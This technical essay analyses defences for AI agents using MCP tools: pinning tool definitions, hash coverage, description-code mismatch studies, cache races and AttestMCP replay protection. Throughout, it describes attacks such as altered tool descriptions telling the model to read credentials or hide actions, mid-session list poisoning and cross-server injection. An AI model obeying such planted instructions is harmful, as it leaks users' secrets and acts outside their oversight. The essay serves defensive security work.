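In February 2026 Mindgard, a security company, reported persistent folder trust in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. All three vendors closed the reports as intended behaviour or as information only. OpenAI objected that frequent prompts would teach users to approve without reading. Mindgard replied that the relevant files rarely change once a project is set up, but gave no measurements. This seems plausible if we consider only the short configuration file.

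If the approved command is `node server.js` and the script is in the repository, an attacker can rewrite the script without changing the command, so the hash Belt proposes would still match. Datadog Security Labs found a related gap in Codex hooks, which are commands that run at set points in a session. The user reviews a hook's exact definition but not the contents of the file it refers to. Mindgard therefore wants the hash to include referenced files. In an active project, though, the team may edit those scripts every week, and each edit would bring another prompt. A client could reduce the burden by showing the changed lines and their author, as Mindgard suggests, and by asking only when someone else made the change.

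### What a hash covers at each layer

Five things can change between approval and a later call. The table assumes that the client or its launcher saved a digest at approval wherever it could compute one.

| Layer | What to hash | What a match shows | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch command | command, arguments, environment variables, web address | the client will start the server in the same way | the package or script that the command refers to |
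| Package | the server's archive file, or its source at one commit | the server's own code is the same | its dependencies |
| Dependencies | every archive in the lock file | the launcher installed the same libraries | files on disk after installation, and code that the program downloads while running |
| Tool definition | every field that reaches the model or the user | the model reads the same text | all of the code |
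| Remote backend | nothing the client can obtain | nothing | the whole service |

Existing programs usually cover one or two layers. mcpguards' *mcp-lock* records the exact version and archive hash of each npm server, but lists Python servers as "not lockable", so it would have skipped the servers in Corelight's lab. A container image is a convenient way to cover more layers because it normally includes both the server and its libraries, and the image's digest fixes both. An ordinary tag such as "1.2" can later point to a different image.

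Docker pins each local server in its MCP catalogue to one commit. When someone proposes a newer commit, AI agents review the new code and a person makes the final decision. Docker warns that hidden instructions in the code could influence the reviewing agents too. The commit itself doesn't fix dependency versions, as Corelight's servers show, so the image built from it matters too.

At the package and dependency layers, an installer compares an archive with its hash only during installation. If malware edits the installed files a week later, the lock file still looks correct. The launcher would have to hash the files again before each start, or keep them where the user's own programs cannot write.

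The remote backend differs from the other four because the client never has the code. The client receives only responses, which many different programs could produce. It could ask the server for a digest of its program, but the operator can send the digest of a harmless version while running another. ETDI's hash of the API contract covers the description of the backend, not its code.

Some processors can sign a record of the software they loaded, a technique called remote attestation. A client could use this record to check a remote program against a published build. The client would have to trust the processor's manufacturer, someone would have to review the build, and the program might still call another service that offers no attestation. MCP has no standard field for such a record.

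Local servers often have a remote backend too. The official Postmark server, for example, passes emails to Postmark's own service. A user who pins the command, package, dependencies and definitions still relies on the company to deliver those emails as requested.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

Users who rely on a pin assume that the description was accurate when they approved it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, using 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. They count a tool as inconsistent if its code does something other than the described task or has side effects that the description omits. One tool was described as providing local weather forecasts, but its code looked up exchange rates.

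The program DCIChecker first extracts a tool's description and code, following calls to other functions in the same project up to three levels deep. It then asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether the description and code are consistent, and separately whether they are inconsistent. If the two answers contradict each other, it uses a third prompt to decide between them.

The wording of the question greatly affected the results. On 400 real tools that the researchers also checked by hand, the first question alone found only 47% of the mismatches. The second question found all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged had no mismatch. With all three prompts, 96% of the flagged tools had mismatches.

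DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93% of the whole collection. Excluding the 2,170 tools that had no description to compare, it flagged 11.2% of the remaining 17,030. Flagged tools appeared on 775 servers (35%), and 183 of those servers account for 60% of the cases.

The true share of mismatched tools may be somewhat higher. Of the 400 checked tools, DCIChecker had flagged 200 and passed 200, and five of those it passed were mismatches. If the same 2.5% applies to all the roughly 15,100 tools it passed, it missed about 380, and the share rises to around 13%. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only five errors. DCIChecker found 97.5% of the mismatches in the balanced sample, but by the same estimate it would have found about 83% of those in the full collection.

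Most of these mismatches are not attacks. Three quarters concern the tool's main function, and the most common kind, at 35.4% of all cases, is a description that overstates what the code can do. An agent that chooses such a tool may fail at its task. The other quarter are undeclared side effects, such as changing files or sending data to an outside service, and these matter more for security. The BCC line in `postmark-mcp` would be one of these side effects.

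Vaughan, in *MCP Description-Code Inconsistency and the Tool Trust Gap*, reports a lower figure for servers from a second study, in which Li and colleagues examined 10,240 servers and found substantial mismatches in about 13%. In one of their examples, a financial server's descriptions left out functions that submit and cancel real trading orders. The two studies' figures are hard to compare because Shi and colleagues count a server if even one of its tools has any kind of mismatch. When Shi's team rebuilt Li's method from its published description and ran it on their own hand-checked tools, it found 90 of the 197 mismatches.

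Both studies examined the code at a single point in time, so they don't show how often a correct description becomes wrong after approval. Shi and colleagues name outdated documentation as one cause of wrong descriptions, meaning a developer changed the code but didn't update the text. A definition pin gives no alert in that case, and if the description was wrong from the start, the pin preserves the error.

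Running a check like DCIChecker before approval would therefore give the pin a better baseline, and rerunning it after each update could reveal new behaviour that the unchanged description doesn't mention. DCIChecker reads only the project's own code, so it can miss a harmful change in a dependency, and it can't check a remote server unless the operator publishes the code.

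## Pins in agent frameworks that fetch tools at runtime

A reviewed baseline is useless if the client compares it with the wrong copy of a tool definition. Agent frameworks, the libraries for building agents, fetch tool lists while the agent runs and often cache them, so one program can hold several copies of a definition at once. The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 changed how a client decides when to fetch a new list.

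### Listing tools without a session

Before the July revision of the Model Context Protocol, a remote server could open a session during the handshake and give the client an ID to send in the `Mcp-Session-Id` header of every later request. A mid-session change was one that happened while that ID was valid. The July revision removed both the handshake and the header, so each `tools/list` request is now independent of earlier ones.

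*The New MCP Specification*, an analysis by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri for the security company Akamai, counts this as an improvement because an attacker who stole a session ID could impersonate the user. It also warns that developers now have to build security boundaries that the protocol used to provide. It doesn't discuss tool lists, but the limit on how long an approval lasts is one of those boundaries.

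A developer could let a pin last for one network connection, one agent run or one conversation. The conversation seems the best unit for detecting changes, because everything in it stays in the model's input, including output influenced by an earlier definition. The adapter in *Tool Definition Pinning* stores one baseline per `Mcp-Session-Id`. For clients that follow the new revision, the adapter needs another key, such as a conversation ID from the application.

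Under Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), clients now have to request notices of tool list changes by opening a long-lived stream with a `subscriptions/listen` request that includes `toolsListChanged: true`. The server first acknowledges which kinds of notice it will send. If a stdio connection breaks, the client must subscribe again, because the server keeps no record of earlier subscriptions. A change during the break produces no notice, so a careful client fetches the list again after every reconnection.

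Clients that don't subscribe rely on the lifetime the server attaches to each list. A list that arrives at 10:00 with a five-minute lifetime is fresh until 10:05. After that, the client should fetch a new list the next time it needs one, but the Model Context Protocol lets it keep using the old list if the fetch fails. The client may also fetch early if a call returns an error suggesting that the tool is gone or its parameters have changed. A malicious server can return such an error to prompt an early fetch and deliver a new description mid-conversation without sending a notice.

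Model Context Protocol's *TTL for list results*, the design record for these lifetimes, considers a malicious server that sets a very long one and rates the risk as minimal, since clients may ignore the hint. A temporary break-in is a harder case, because an attacker who controls an honest server for ten minutes can send a poisoned list with a one-month lifetime. A client that follows the hint will keep that list long after the operator has repaired the server, unless it receives a change notice. The official Python library for MCP caps every lifetime at 24 hours, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*.

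With no session to rely on, a client that wants to detect changes has to store several things itself:

- its own identifier for the server, such as the exact address
- the user or authorization under which it fetched the list
- the approved text and digest of each tool
- the digests of the definitions that the model read in each conversation, so that an investigator can later find out which conversations a poisoned one reached

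The Python library's cache uses keys that would also suit pins. Each key contains the server's exact address, without login details, and a user label, which the application should derive from a verified credential. The library doesn't normalize addresses, because `?tenant=a` and `?tenant=b` may belong to two different customers. A cached list can expire after five minutes, but the pin must last longer so that the client can compare the next list with it.

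### Where three implementations fetch and check

The OpenAI Agents SDK calls `list_tools()` on each MCP server in every agent run, according to OpenAI's *Model context protocol (MCP)* documentation as of January 2026. OpenAI's *Running agents* defines a run as one turn of the application, and a run can include several model calls. Three user questions in one conversation therefore cause at least three fetches, and the model may receive a different tool definition for the third question than for the first.

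To avoid the delay of fetching the tool list again, a developer can set `cache_tools_list=True`. The SDK then reuses the list until the program calls `invalidate_tools_cache()`. OpenAI's source code sets no time limit on this, so a program that runs for weeks can use the same list throughout. This protects the model from later changes to the tool definitions but can leave it with outdated schemas. OpenAI recommends the option only for definitions that don't change frequently.

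Developers can put a hash check in the SDK's `tool_filter` by supplying a function that receives each tool and its server's name and decides whether the agent may see the tool. The function can hash the definition and hide the tool if the digest doesn't match the pinned one. It can also run asynchronously, so it could wait while a person reviews the change. It can't replace the new text with the approved text.

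With OpenAI's hosted MCP tools, the developer's code can't compare tool definitions with their pins before the model reads them, because OpenAI's service lists and calls the tools. The developer can require approval before each call, but by then the model has already read the description. OpenAI's example also approves calls by tool name, so it would still approve calls to a tool whose description had changed if the name stayed the same. OpenAI's *MCP connections* explains that the Agents API also discovers tools and calls servers itself. In both cases, a developer could give OpenAI the address of a gateway that compares the definitions with the pins before passing them on.

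LangChain, another widely used framework, has a new MCP component that replaces its older adapters, as Runkle (2026), in *MCP in LangChain*, announced in September. It is still in beta. The program calls `list_tools()` on an `MCPAdapter`, receives a list of tool objects and passes them to the function that builds the agent. The check can go between those two steps:

```python
tools = await adapter.list_tools()
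approved = [t for t in tools if digest(t) == pins.get(t.name)]
agent = create_agent(model=model, tools=approved)
```

Here `digest` stands for the developer's chosen hashing steps, and `pins` holds the approved digests. The code leaves out any tool that has changed or has no pin. When an agent uses several servers, LangChain adds a prefix to each tool name, so `search` becomes `billing_search`. The developer has to make the pins from the renamed tools, because a digest that includes the original name won't match.

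LangChain can optionally cache the tool list for the lifetime the server sets, and the program can fetch a fresh list or skip the cache. But the tool objects stay usable after the program closes the adapter, and each call opens a new connection if none is open. An agent built once at startup therefore keeps its original definitions regardless of caching. For deployments with many runs, LangChain recommends rebuilding the agent for each run.

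If a program connects to several servers through a single LangChain configuration, all the connections fall back to the oldest protocol that any of the servers requires. Older protocols don't specify cache lifetimes for LangChain to follow, so one old server can make LangChain query the network again for every discovery on every server.

The older LangChain adapters offer interceptors, which are functions that run around each tool call. An interceptor can stop a call to a changed tool, but by then the model has already received the tool's description. Another framework, Pydantic AI, avoided stale lists by neither caching tools nor subscribing to changes, at least in a version from before the July revision. A check there has to run every time the framework lists the tools.

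A gateway can do the checking outside the framework. The adapter in *Tool Definition Pinning* waits until all the server's tools are registered before it stores a baseline, so it doesn't pin an incomplete list. Zuplo, a company that sells an MCP gateway, offers a narrower control: administrators choose which tools to publish, and the gateway hides the rest and blocks calls to them. This stops new tools but lets through a changed description of a published one. In *A Remote MCP Server Can Rug Pull You*, Totten (2026) acknowledged in June that the gateway did not yet pin definitions automatically. The gateway can also rewrite definitions, for instance to mark a tool as destructive. A pin should then cover the rewritten version, because the model receives that one.

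| Implementation | When it fetches definitions | How long it keeps them | Where a check fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, own connection | at every run | for the run, or with caching until the program clears the cache | in `tool_filter` |
| OpenAI hosted tool | when OpenAI's service lists them | not stated | in a gateway in front of the server |
| LangChain `MCPAdapter` | when the program calls `list_tools()` | for as long as the agent holds the tool objects | before the program builds the agent |
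| Adapter in *Tool Definition Pinning* | whenever it checks for changes, bypassing the cached list | the baseline lasts one session | built in |

### A checked copy and a different copy in the prompt

Suppose a developer writes the check as a separate step that makes its own request to the server. Definition *A* is the approved version of `list_files`. Definition *B* also tells the model to read a credentials file.

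| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The checker requests the tool list | it receives *A*, and the digest matches |
| 10:00:01 | The server switches to *B* | the checker has already finished |
| 10:00:02 | The framework requests the list for the model | it receives *B* |
| 10:00:03 | The framework builds the prompt | the model reads *B* |

This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Shortening the gap between the two requests doesn't fix it, because a malicious server can answer the first with *A* and the second with *B* even if they arrive a millisecond apart.

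Caches can cause the same error even when the server isn't switching versions. In the official Python library, `client.list_tools()` may return a cached list, while `client.session.list_tools()` always queries the server. Suppose an attacker breaks into a server at 10:00 and the framework caches *B* with a lifetime of one hour. The operator restores *A* at 10:10. At 10:15, the checker queries the server directly, receives *A* and reports a match, but the framework then takes *B* from its cache.

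Conversely, a checker that sends no extra metadata can receive a cached *A* while the framework's own request, which does carry metadata, fetches *B*. This happens because, by default, a call with extra metadata, such as a progress token, always goes to the server. Change notices don't fully prevent mismatches. According to the library's documentation, a call made just as a notice arrives may still get the old entry once more.

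The remedy is to fetch the tool list once, check that copy against the pins, and pass the same copy to the code that builds the prompt. The three lines of LangChain code above do this. Any step that alters a definition, such as adding a prefix or converting a schema, should run before the check. If that isn't possible, the developer can hash the tool definitions in the finished request to the model provider. The check has to run again whenever the framework may have fetched a new list, even between two model calls in the same run.

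User approval has the same weakness. If the client displays a new definition, waits for the user to read it, and then fetches the list again to create the pin, it may pin text the user never saw. The client should store the exact definition it displayed.

### Changes that honest servers make

Most false alarms come from ordinary maintenance, according to trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description*, an unsigned practitioner post that gives no counts. In one example, a developer updates a server from version 1.4.2 to 1.5.0 and gets three alerts because the maintainer reworded three descriptions.

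The post recommends queuing a change for review if the server's version number also changed, and alerting someone at once if it did not. Servers that follow the July revision should identify themselves in each result, so the gateway can read the version alongside the tool list. But the server supplies its own version number, and an attacker can raise it to get a change into the slower queue. Reviewers can use the number to help decide how quickly to look at a change, provided the client blocks the tool in the meantime.

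Servers under development change their descriptions constantly. trackr.live advises teams to disable the alert for these servers, which it says are the most common reason teams switch off the whole check in the second month. This exception is safer if agents that use development servers have no access to production credentials.

*Tool resynchronization*, from the online-shop company BigCommerce, explains that the tools available to a user's account can change after an update to the user's permissions, a feature flag or the configuration. If an agent calls a tool that is no longer available, BigCommerce returns error −32601. The Model Context Protocol uses −32602 in its example of an unknown tool, so a client should treat either code as a sign that its tool list may be out of date.

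The specification encourages developers to put details that may change into tool descriptions. For example, the description of a tool that creates a shopping basket should state how long the basket lasts. If the operator shortens that period from 24 hours to 12, the digest changes and the client raises an alert, even though the change isn't an attack. The agent may still need to take the change into account.

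Definitions for hundreds of tools take up a lot of the model's context, so some clients give the model a search function and load a definition only when a search finds it. The client then has to check each definition against its pin as it loads it. Checking the search index isn't enough if the client fetches the full definition later, because the definition may have changed since the index was built.

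Search results also need checking because the model reads their tool names and summaries before it sees any full definition. An attacker could fill a new tool's description with common words to make it appear in many searches. The client can prevent this by indexing only approved definitions. The adapter in *Tool Definition Pinning* applies its baseline both to ordinary tool lists and to tools that a client discovers through Code Mode, so switching to on-demand discovery doesn't bypass the pin.

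### One digest for the list or several for each tool

A client can compute one digest for the whole list, keep one digest per tool, or accept several approved digests for each tool.

| Event | One digest for the list | One digest per tool | Several approved digests per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server rewords one description | whole list fails | that tool fails | that tool fails, unless someone approved the new text in advance |
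| The server adds a tool | whole list fails | the new tool has no pin | the new tool has no pin |
| A user has fewer permissions than the reviewer | whole list fails | the remaining tools match | the remaining tools match |
| Only some of the server's instances have the new version | the result depends on the instance | the result for changed tools depends on the instance | both versions match after approval |
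| An attacker sends an older approved definition | whole list fails | that tool fails | the old version matches until someone removes its digest |

Hashing the raw response to `tools/list` is the worst option, because the response also contains the list's lifetime and a marker for the next page. An operator who changes the lifetime from five minutes to ten would cause an alert for every tool. Reordering the tools would do the same, and the July revision only recommends that servers keep the order stable.

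Servers send long tool lists in pages, and the specification doesn't guarantee that all the pages reflect the list at the same moment. Suppose a server numbers its tools and sends 50 per page. If it removes tool 10 after the client has fetched the first page, tool 51 moves to position 50 and the client never receives it. A digest of the whole list won't match the pin, although neither version of the list was malicious. With a digest per tool, the client is missing tool 51, but the tools it received still match. A client that needs a complete list can start again from the first page.

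One advantage of the whole-list digest is that it covers the combination of tools that someone reviewed, so it detects a new tool whose description interferes with an old one. A client with a separate digest for each tool gets similar protection if it refuses unpinned tools and reports missing pinned ones.

Approving several digests is most useful during an upgrade. Since July, any request can go to any instance of a server, so a client may receive version 1.4.2, then 1.5.0, then 1.4.2 again while the operator replaces the instances one by one. With a single digest, the client would raise an alert at each switch, but it raises none if a security team has approved both versions. The team should remove the old digest when the upgrade is complete, because otherwise an attacker can bring back an old definition with a known flaw.

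Using one digest per list or one per tool also affects how many tools are blocked after an update. Suppose a company has 20 servers that offer 15 tools each, and each server's monthly update rewords three descriptions. With one digest per list, the company gets 20 alerts a month, and each blocks 15 tools, so reviewers have to release 300 tools. With one digest per tool, it gets 60 alerts and blocks 60 tools. If the client groups the changes from each update, it can show reviewers 20 requests and still block only 60 tools.

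### What to do after a mismatch

The weakest response to a changed definition is a warning. In warning mode, the adapter in *Tool Definition Pinning* adds a note to the list but still delivers the changed definitions. If one of them contains an instruction to the model, the model can follow it before anyone reads the warning.

Blocking only the changed tool causes the least disruption, but it can leave a task half finished. Without protocol sessions, a server that needs to remember something between calls returns an identifier, which the model passes to the next tool. The specification's examples include shopping baskets, open browser windows and database transactions. If the agent opens a transaction and the client then blocks the tool that completes it, the transaction may stay open until the server ends it. A client can avoid some of these interruptions by checking all the tools a task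 needs before the task begins.

Blocking the whole server makes sense when a tool's new definition looks like an attack, such as an instruction to read credentials or hide something from the user. The same operator controls the other tools, and their code may have changed even if their definitions still match. Blocking the server doesn't undo the influence of malicious text the model has already read, so the user should start a new conversation and check which calls the agent made in the old one. The adapter can similarly force the client to start a new session by making the old one unusable.

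If a framework keeps the old definition after a tool changes, calls still go to the changed server, which may interpret the arguments differently. This is a risk even though the model doesn't read the new text and the tool remains available. Suppose a payment tool takes an amount in whole cents, and its new version takes whole euros. The model reads the old definition and sends 50000 to pay 500 euros. The server accepts the number, since both versions require an integer, and pays 50,000 euros.

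A changed default can do damage without appearing in the call. If a file-deletion tool used to do a trial run by default but now deletes immediately, a call written for the old version may delete files. A renamed parameter is less dangerous, because the server will probably reject the call. Keeping the old definition also does not protect against a malicious operator, who can process the arguments however they like.

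Frameworks can keep using old tool definitions by accident after the server changes. This happens with a LangChain agent built at startup and an OpenAI agent with a cached tool list. A client that keeps an old definition deliberately should send the calls to a server that still runs the matching version, for example at a separate address. Otherwise it is safer to block the tool.

If a user is present, the client can also ask them whether to accept the changed tool. It should show the old and new text together, with invisible characters marked, and keep the tool out of the prompt until the user decides. An agent that runs overnight has to follow a decision made in advance, and blocking the changed tool is a sensible default.

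In the imaginary company above, 500 employees who each use all 20 servers would together face 10,000 grouped requests a month and would soon stop reading them. Trail of Bits recommends a central security team, which would have only 20 requests a month to review. That team would still approve 720 changed descriptions a year, perhaps without ever seeing an attack. trackr.live suggests scanning changed descriptions for suspicious instructions and using the result to raise an alert's priority. The team could then read the most suspicious changes first, but it would still have to review the rest, since an attacker can word an instruction to avoid the scanner.

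## AttestMCP: nonces, timestamps and their measured cost

Even if every tool definition matches its pin, an attacker can copy a valid call and send it to the server again. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, proposed a remedy in January. Their extension, AttestMCP, adds four values to each message: a server identifier, a timestamp, a 32-byte random nonce and an HMAC. With these values, the earlier invoice payment would look like this:

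```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "pay_invoice",
    "arguments": { "invoice": "INV-204", "amount_eur": 500 }
  },
  "mcpsec": {
    "server_id": "billing-server",
    "timestamp": 1790848800,
    "nonce": "(32 random bytes)",
    "hmac": "(32 bytes)"
  }
}
```

The timestamp counts the seconds since 1970 and stands for 10:00:00 UTC on 1 October 2026.

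AttestMCP also has parts unrelated to replay. Servers need certificates that list what they may do, the client marks requests that come from a server, and the user must approve any transfer of data between servers.

### One payment and its copies

The validity window is 30 seconds, and the receiver keeps up to 1,000 nonces per server. A billing server that follows these rules would treat the payment and four copies of it like this:

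| Arrival | Message | HMAC | Timestamp | Nonce | Server's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | original | valid | current | new | stores the nonce and pays |
| 10:00:05 | exact copy | valid | 5 seconds old | already stored | rejects it |
| 10:00:05 | copy with a new nonce | invalid | not checked | not checked | rejects it |
| 10:01:00 | exact copy | valid | 60 seconds old | not checked | rejects it |
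| 10:01:00 | copy with a new timestamp | invalid | not checked | not checked | rejects it |

By 10:01 the server may have deleted the nonce, so it needs the timestamp to recognise the late copy. The server should also verify the HMAC before it stores a nonce, because otherwise anyone could fill the store with invented ones.

The server can reject the two altered copies only if the HMAC covers the nonce and the timestamp. Maloyan and Namiot write that the HMAC binds a message's content to the server's identity, but they don't list the fields. Maloyan, in the PhD thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), gives a formula without either value:

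*HMAC(k, session ‖ tool ‖ hash(arguments))*

Here *k* is a key for the session, and ‖ joins the values. The thesis treats replay protection as a separate mechanism. Unless that mechanism authenticates the nonce and timestamp, an attacker can replace both in a copied payment and the HMAC will still match. Computing the HMAC over the whole canonicalized message, except the HMAC field itself, prevents this.

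If a client's clock is fast, the server may accept a replayed call. Suppose the clock is 20 seconds ahead and stamps a call 10:00:20 when the real time is 10:00:00. With a 30-second validity window, the timestamp stays valid until 10:00:50. If the server deletes the nonce 30 seconds after the call arrives, it will accept a copy at 10:00:40. The server should keep each nonce until the timestamp expires, and reject timestamps more than a few seconds in the future. A client whose clock is more than 30 seconds slow can't make any calls, because the server rejects them all as expired.

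A restart erases nonces that the server keeps only in memory. To prevent replays of earlier messages, the server can reject any message timestamped before the restart time plus its allowance for fast clocks. A few legitimate calls will fail as a result.

### Which side keeps the nonces

Maloyan and Namiot have the client keep the nonces, but their sample message is a `tools/call`, which the client sends and the server receives. A client can't stop a copy that an attacker sends straight to the server. The program that receives a message has to check its nonce, so both sides may need a store:

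| Message | Who must detect a copy | Effect of a successful replay |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | server | the server repeats the action |
| Request for the tool list | server | the server sends the list again, which is usually harmless |
| Result of a call | client | the model may read an outdated answer |
| Notice of a changed tool list | client | the client fetches the list needlessly |

A store in the client made more sense for the December 2024 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Maloyan and Namiot analysed. Servers could then send the client their own requests, including requests for its model to generate text, a feature called sampling. The July 2026 revision requires servers to put such requests in their responses instead.

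The client could detect replayed results without a store if the server included the call's nonce when computing each result's HMAC. An old result then wouldn't match a later call, even one with the same ID. Maloyan and Namiot don't propose this.

The sample message also doesn't identify the sender. In a `tools/call`, the `server_id` names the recipient, which prevents a copy of the message from working at a second server that has the same key. But a server with many users also has to find the right user's key to check the HMAC. A developer could add a key identifier to the message or look up the key through the user's access token.

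The two sides also need a way to agree on that key. In Maloyan's thesis, they do so when they initialize the connection, but the protocol's July revision removed that step. Developers using the current protocol would have to set up the key at another point, such as when the user logs in.

### More than 1,000 messages in 30 seconds

A store of 1,000 nonces covers a 30-second window only up to about 33 messages a second. One person's agent will rarely exchange that many messages with a server, so the limit is adequate for a client but low for a server. If 2,000 users each make one call every 30 seconds, the server receives about 67 calls a second, twice the limit.

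When a store of *N* nonces is full and drops the oldest for each new one, it keeps each nonce for *N/r* seconds, where *r* is the number of messages per second. If that is shorter than the validity window *W*, the server will accept a replayed message during the remaining *W − N/r* seconds. For example, with 1,000 nonces, a 30-second window and 50 messages a second, the store drops each nonce after 20 seconds, but the timestamp is valid for another 10.

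The server could instead refuse new messages until an old nonce expires. The table compares the two policies at a steady rate.

| Messages per second | If the store drops old nonces: time in which a copy passes | If the server refuses new messages: share refused |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | none |
| 50 | 10 seconds | 33% |
| 100 | 20 seconds | 67% |
| 1,000 | 29 seconds | 97% |

Maloyan and Namiot don't specify what happens when the store is full, though their term "sliding window" suggests that the store drops the oldest nonce. That is a poor choice for payments, because an attacker with an account on the server can push out another user's nonce and then replay that user's payment. To push it out, the attacker sends 1,000 valid calls of their own, which takes two seconds at 500 calls a second.

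Refusing new messages prevents the replay but allows denial of service. The same 1,000 calls fill the store, and the server then rejects new messages from all users for up to 30 seconds. Giving each user a separate store prevents both attacks, because an attacker can then fill only their own.

A server with limited memory can use a third policy. When the store is full, it drops the nonce with the oldest timestamp and from then on rejects any message whose timestamp is equally old or older. At 50 messages a second, this shortens the window from 30 seconds to 20, and calls fail only if they take more than 20 seconds to arrive. The policy works only with finer timestamps than the whole seconds in AttestMCP's sample, because otherwise a burst of more than 1,000 calls within one second would make the server reject current calls too.

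Most servers have enough memory to keep more than 1,000 nonces. They need room for *r × W* of them, so 10,000 messages a second require 300,000 nonces. The nonces themselves take up 9.6 megabytes, and the data structure around them perhaps several times that.

Developers could also shorten the window from 30 seconds to 10. A store of 1,000 nonces would then be enough for 100 messages a second, but the server would reject more legitimate calls that arrive slowly or come from a client with an inaccurate clock.

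*HTTPA/2* (2022), a protocol design for web services, avoids storing a growing list of used nonces by numbering requests once the connection is set up. The receiver keeps only the last number and rejects any message whose number isn't higher. This works without timestamps, but it suits agents less well because they often make several calls at once. If call 8 arrives before call 7, the server rejects call 7. The server could accept some out-of-order calls by also recording which of the last 64 numbers it has seen. It would still need a separate counter for each client.

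### Latency

Maloyan and Namiot report these processing times per message. "Cold" means the program has to validate the server's certificate, and "warm" means it has a cached result.

| Step | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate validation, cold | 4.2 ms | 12.3 ms |
| Certificate validation, cached | 0.3 ms | 0.8 ms |
| HMAC | 0.3 ms | 0.6 ms |
| Nonce lookup and storage | 0.1 ms | 0.3 ms |
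| Total, cold | 8.3 ms | 21.7 ms |
| Total, warm | 2.4 ms | 6.2 ms |

The medians of the listed steps add up to 4.6 ms cold and 0.7 ms warm, which is 3.7 and 1.7 ms less than the totals. Medians don't have to add up exactly, but these gaps are large. A single omitted step that takes the same time in both cases wouldn't explain them, because the gaps would then be equal.

Replay protection accounts for only the 0.4 ms spent on the HMAC and the nonce. Most of the remaining latency in the cold case comes from the certificate, which a server doesn't need for detecting a copied call.

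Even the full 8.3 ms is small next to the 500 to 2,000 ms that Maloyan and Namiot give for a typical model response. But they measured a median of only 12.4 ms for a message to a local server and 23.7 ms for one over HTTP, so the warm overhead adds about a fifth to the first and a tenth to the second. The extra fields also add roughly 170 bytes to each message if the nonce and HMAC use base64.

Maloyan's thesis also describes a mechanism called AttestMCP, but reports a much lower time of 0.08 ms per call on a 3 GHz server processor. That is less than the paper's figure for the HMAC alone. The thesis version checks the HMAC, looks up the tool in a table of permitted calls and validates the arguments. Certificates and replay protection are separate mechanisms in the thesis, so the 0.08 ms doesn't include a nonce lookup.

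The thesis also gives the 8.3 ms figure, but as the most that all the defences together add to a message in steady operation. In the paper, it is the median for cold messages, so half of them took longer. The thesis's description would fit the paper's warm measurements, 99% of which were at or below 6.2 ms.

The 0.1 ms for a nonce lookup is plausible if the checking program keeps the nonces in its own memory. If several instances of a server share a nonce store, each lookup requires a network request. Within one data centre, that request might take around a millisecond, which is more than the HMAC and the local lookup combined.

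### Attack success with and without AttestMCP

Maloyan and Namiot tested AttestMCP on 847 attack scenarios. They adapted 710 from InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two benchmarks for prompt injection, and wrote the other 137 themselves. AttestMCP reduced the share of successful attacks from 52.8% to 12.4%.

| Attack | Without AttestMCP | With AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in data that a server retrieves | 47.8% | 18.4% |
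| Manipulated tool results | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| One server influencing calls to another | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Malicious sampling requests | 67.2% | 11.3% |

None of these attacks is a replay, so the fall doesn't measure how well the nonces work. As with any prompt injection, the resulting calls have fresh nonces and valid HMACs, and Maloyan acknowledges in the thesis that an HMAC doesn't show the intent behind a call.

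The researchers tested the defences together, so the results don't show what each one contributed. For attacks from one server on another, the isolation rule could explain the entire improvement, because the 8.7% in the table is also the paper's figure for strict isolation. Strict isolation blocks all data transfer between servers, and agents completed only 61.8% of their tasks under it, compared with 94.2% without isolation.

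AttestMCP's default setting is supposed to be less strict and ask the user before each transfer. With that setting, 31.7% of the attacks succeeded and agents completed 87.4% of their tasks. Maloyan and Namiot don't explain why their final result matches the strict setting. They also assume that users read each request carefully, but concede that people who see many requests may approve them out of habit.

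The 12.4% also warrants caution because the attacks were not adapted to AttestMCP's defences and the three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B) date from 2024. Sampling has also changed since then, and the current draft of the Model Context Protocol deprecates it. The thesis gives the fall as 53.7% to 12.4%, but 53.7% is the average of the first three categories, without sampling. With AttestMCP, the same three average 13.8%.

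Maloyan and Namiot's test setup couldn't have measured protection against replayed calls, because it ran AttestMCP as an additional layer in the client. An attacker who sends a copied call directly to the server bypasses the client.

The researchers could test the check by putting it in the server, recording a valid payment, and sending copies after 1, 25 and 35 seconds, some with a new nonce or timestamp. They would repeat this at 20 and 50 messages a second and count how often the server paid. If the server drops its oldest nonces, the copy sent after 25 seconds should fail at the lower rate and succeed at the higher one.

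### Request IDs as replay protection

AttestMCP's nonce would be unnecessary if MCP's request IDs already prevented replay. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) claim in *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* that the IDs do prevent it, at least within a session. Maloyan and Namiot, however, list replay protection as missing from MCP, and *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes MCP sessions as lacking built-in nonces.

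Yan and colleagues have a point about responses. A client expects one response to each open request, so it can discard a second one. The server has no comparable expectation about requests. At the time, the Model Context Protocol still banned reusing a request ID within a session, but an attacker can ignore that rule. The paper's example server runs a database query and copies the request's ID into its answer without recording it, so it would run the query again if the same request arrived again.

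A server could record message IDs and reject repeats, but an attacker can change the ID in a copied message from 7 to 8. MCP has no HMAC that would reveal the change, and Yan and colleagues note that the protocol doesn't authenticate messages. Sessions didn't reliably keep outsiders out either. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026) describes a flaw in the official Python library that let anyone who knew a session's ID send messages in that session, even with an access token that wasn't the session owner's.

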